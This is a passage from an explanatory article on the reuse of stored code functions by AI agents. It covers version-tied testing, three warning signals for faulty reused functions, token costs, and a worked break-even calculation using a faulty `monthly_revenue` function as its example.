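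He and Yang also tie each test result to one exact version of a skill, so earlier passes don't count for a revised version. They acknowledge that the tests don't guarantee success on new inputs. For example, repeating requests from 2025 on the 2025 file would not have exposed the fault in `monthly_revenue`. But once the company adds the March 2026 request and its correct answer, 150,000, to the tests, every later version must pass that test too.

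Besides the reuse trap, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose two other warning signals. A company could check all three before each new release of an agent:

| Signal | What changes | Would it reveal the fault in `monthly_revenue`? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent rot | Agents complete as many tasks as before, but a reused function does worse on held-out tests | Only if the tests include a two-year file |
| Reuse trap | Reuse rises, but a smaller share of it is in successful tasks | Only if someone notices the wrong reports |
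| Regression delta | A task that agents used to complete now fails | Yes, if the agent repeats the old task on the current file |

They suggest blocking a release if held-out scores or the share of correct reuse fall on a fixed set of tasks, but they don't report trying this on successive releases. Fixed tests also wouldn't catch the problem with `monthly_revenue`, because its code never changed and so its score on the same files wouldn't change either. Repeating the function's first task on the current file would work better, because the March 2025 total would come out as 270,000 instead of 120,000.

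### Is storing the function worth the cost?

Saving basic records adds little delay, which Kaliyev and Maryanskyy put at milliseconds per task. Keeping copies of the data can be much harder. A small sales file takes almost no space, but a company may be unable to save every version of a large data lake.

Testing and repairing functions takes extra computing. The system built by Shi and colleagues used about 3.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task as Voyager. It also made a diamond tool in all six runs, while Voyager did so in two. The method by He and Yang used 7.7 million tokens to build one library from 170 problems. Methods with less testing used as few as 0.8 million, but another method used 14.5 million.

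A simple calculation shows when storing a function pays off. Let $w$ be the cost of writing new code for one task, $T$ the cost of testing and retesting a stored function, and $L$ the expected cost of tracing and correcting its errors. If running the stored function costs almost nothing, it is cheaper over $N$ tasks when

$$N>1+\frac{T+L}{w}.$$

Suppose new code costs 20 cents per task, testing costs 5 dollars in total, and the function has a 30% chance of needing to be withdrawn. If the company has no records and a withdrawal costs 200 dollars in staff time, $L$ is 60 dollars and storing the function takes 326 tasks to pay off. If good records reduce the staff time to 20 dollars, it takes 56 tasks.

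These prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of correcting errors in newly written code. Including that cost would make storing functions more attractive. The calculation also leaves out the harm a wrong result does before anyone finds it.
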